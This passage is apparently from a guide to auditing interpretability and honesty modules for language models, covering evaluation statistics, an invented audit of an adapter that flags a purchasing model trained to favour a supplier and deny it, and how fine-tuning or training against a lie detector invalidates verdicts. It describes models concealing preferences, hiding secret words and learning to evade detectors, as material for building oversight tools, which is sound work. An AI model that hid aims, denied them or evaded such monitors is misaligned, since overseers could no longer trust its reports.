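Even the corrected formulas are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. Six kinds of lie are too few groups for these formulas, so developers should report the six results separately.

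Evidence for a claim about a training method should be counted in training runs, because ten thousand answers from one adapter don't show how a second adapter would turn out with a different random seed. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of models with two more orderings of the data, and the tools' scores changed little. That is reassuring, although the tools were generally poor at finding that family's quirk.

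### When a test finds no failures

If a module fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* that makes this chance 5% is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. This bound is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 300 trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%.

This rule of three requires independent trials. Suppose the 300 prompts are 50 rewordings of each of six requests, and all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together. Then there are only six independent trials, and solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 39%.

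The trials also have to resemble the cases the module will handle. A user searching for a weakness doesn't send random prompts, so the 1% bound doesn't apply to attacks. It also doesn't apply if developers found failures, fixed them, and reran the same 300 prompts.

The test must also be able to detect failures. If positive controls show that the judge detects only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

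Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the use. A module that makes a million decisions a month could fail 10,000 times a month at that rate. Barez and colleagues note that standards for interpretability are still evolving, so developers mostly have to choose their own thresholds. They should choose them before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever score the module gets.

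### An invented audit of an honesty adapter

A company uses a language model to order supplies. The company worries that the model might favour one supplier and deny it, so it trains an honesty adapter. The adapter's designated role is to output "yes" if the model has a concealed preference and "no" otherwise, along with a score. If the output is "yes", software holds the order for review. The main rival function is guessing the answer from the conversation.

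The auditors make 60 copies of the model. They train 30 to favour a supplier and deny it, and give the other 30 the same amount of unrelated training. They ask every copy the same questions and keep only conversations in which both groups gave identical denials. Each copy contributes 20 conversations, and the adapter's majority answer across them is its verdict on that copy. Before testing, the auditors decide that the adapter must be right on at least 54 of the 60 copies, and on at least 16 of 20 copies for each new kind of concealed aim.

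The test is first checked with two controls. The positive control is an adapter trained to report a fixed pattern added to the activations of 30 copies, and it scores 60 out of 60. The negative control, an adapter of the same size trained on ordinary purchasing text, scores 33. The test can therefore detect an adapter that reads the model, and it doesn't give every adapter a high score.

| Claim | Test | Result | Alternative ruled out |
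|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are correct | Compare with the planted truth | 57 of 60: pass | The adapter guesses |
| They come from inside the model | Give a trained text-only baseline the same denials | Baseline gets 31 of 60: pass | The adapter judges only the text |
| The system uses them | Set the output to "yes" on 300 random orders and "no" on another 300 | Software holds all of the first set and none of the second: pass | The software ignores the adapter |
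| They carry nothing extra | Predict which of two customers placed the order from the score, with the true answer held fixed | AUROC 0.52, or 0.51 with shuffled labels: pass | The score readily identifies the customer |
| All this holds on new kinds | Test six other concealed aims, with 20 copies each | 18, 19, 17, 18, 11 and 10 right: fail | None. The adapter may recognise only some ways of learning an aim |

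The first result, 95% accuracy, has a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 99% when the auditors count copies rather than conversations. Treating all 1,200 conversations as independent would give a margin of about 1 percentage point, which overstates the precision. The leakage result covers only the customer's identity. To check that the leakage test works, the auditors hide a customer code in the last decimals of the score, and the AUROC rises to 0.98.

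The adapter does no better than guessing on the two kinds in which the copies learned their aim from rewards. In the other four, the copies learned it from written examples, as in the adapter's training. Pooling all six kinds would give 78% and hide this failure.

A "yes" from the adapter is worth investigating, but a "no" isn't enough to clear an order. Nobody at the company is likely to write examples that teach the model to favour a supplier. An accidental preference would more probably come from rewards, and the adapter fails in those cases. The developers can add such cases to the adapter's training, but those kinds would then no longer be held out, so the next audit would need new ones.

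### When a verdict expires

An audit applies to one version of the adapter on one version of the model. Further training of the model can change the activations that the adapter reads, even if the adapter stays the same. Training unrelated to the module's role can also have this effect, and Kaplan cites evidence that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

A retest can miss a change in behavior if it uses only the default settings. In Kaplan's experiments, a model that reasons before answering behaved as well after training on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful as after training on correct advice alone, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. When he switched its reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose, and its activations showed the same trend. An audit should therefore record the reasoning setting and test the model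 with reasoning on and off.

Fine-tuning the module can also invalidate the verdict, even when the fine-tuning is meant to adapt the module to the model it will audit. In the July 2026 study by Bersia and Gaintseva, describers trained on a model that was hiding a word were much worse at recovering that word than the describer trained on the original model. The failure was specific to that word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", describers trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but report "moon", and those trained on "moon" did the reverse.

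The researchers removed the describers' training updates from one group of layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 of the 36 did the most to restore the missing word, so training had apparently changed how the describer turned the information into an answer. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the effect was smaller when the models had learned to refuse questions about their secret. But the results are enough to show that describers need a new audit after fine-tuning.

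A verdict is also no longer valid once developers use the module's score as a training signal, because the model can then learn to change the score without changing the behaviour. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion.

Developers can rerun the original test to look for changes. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after training, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The choice of test cases can also create a blind spot. The fine-tuned describers lost much less accuracy on other words than on the word used in training, so a retest that left out that word would have shown less than half of the damage.
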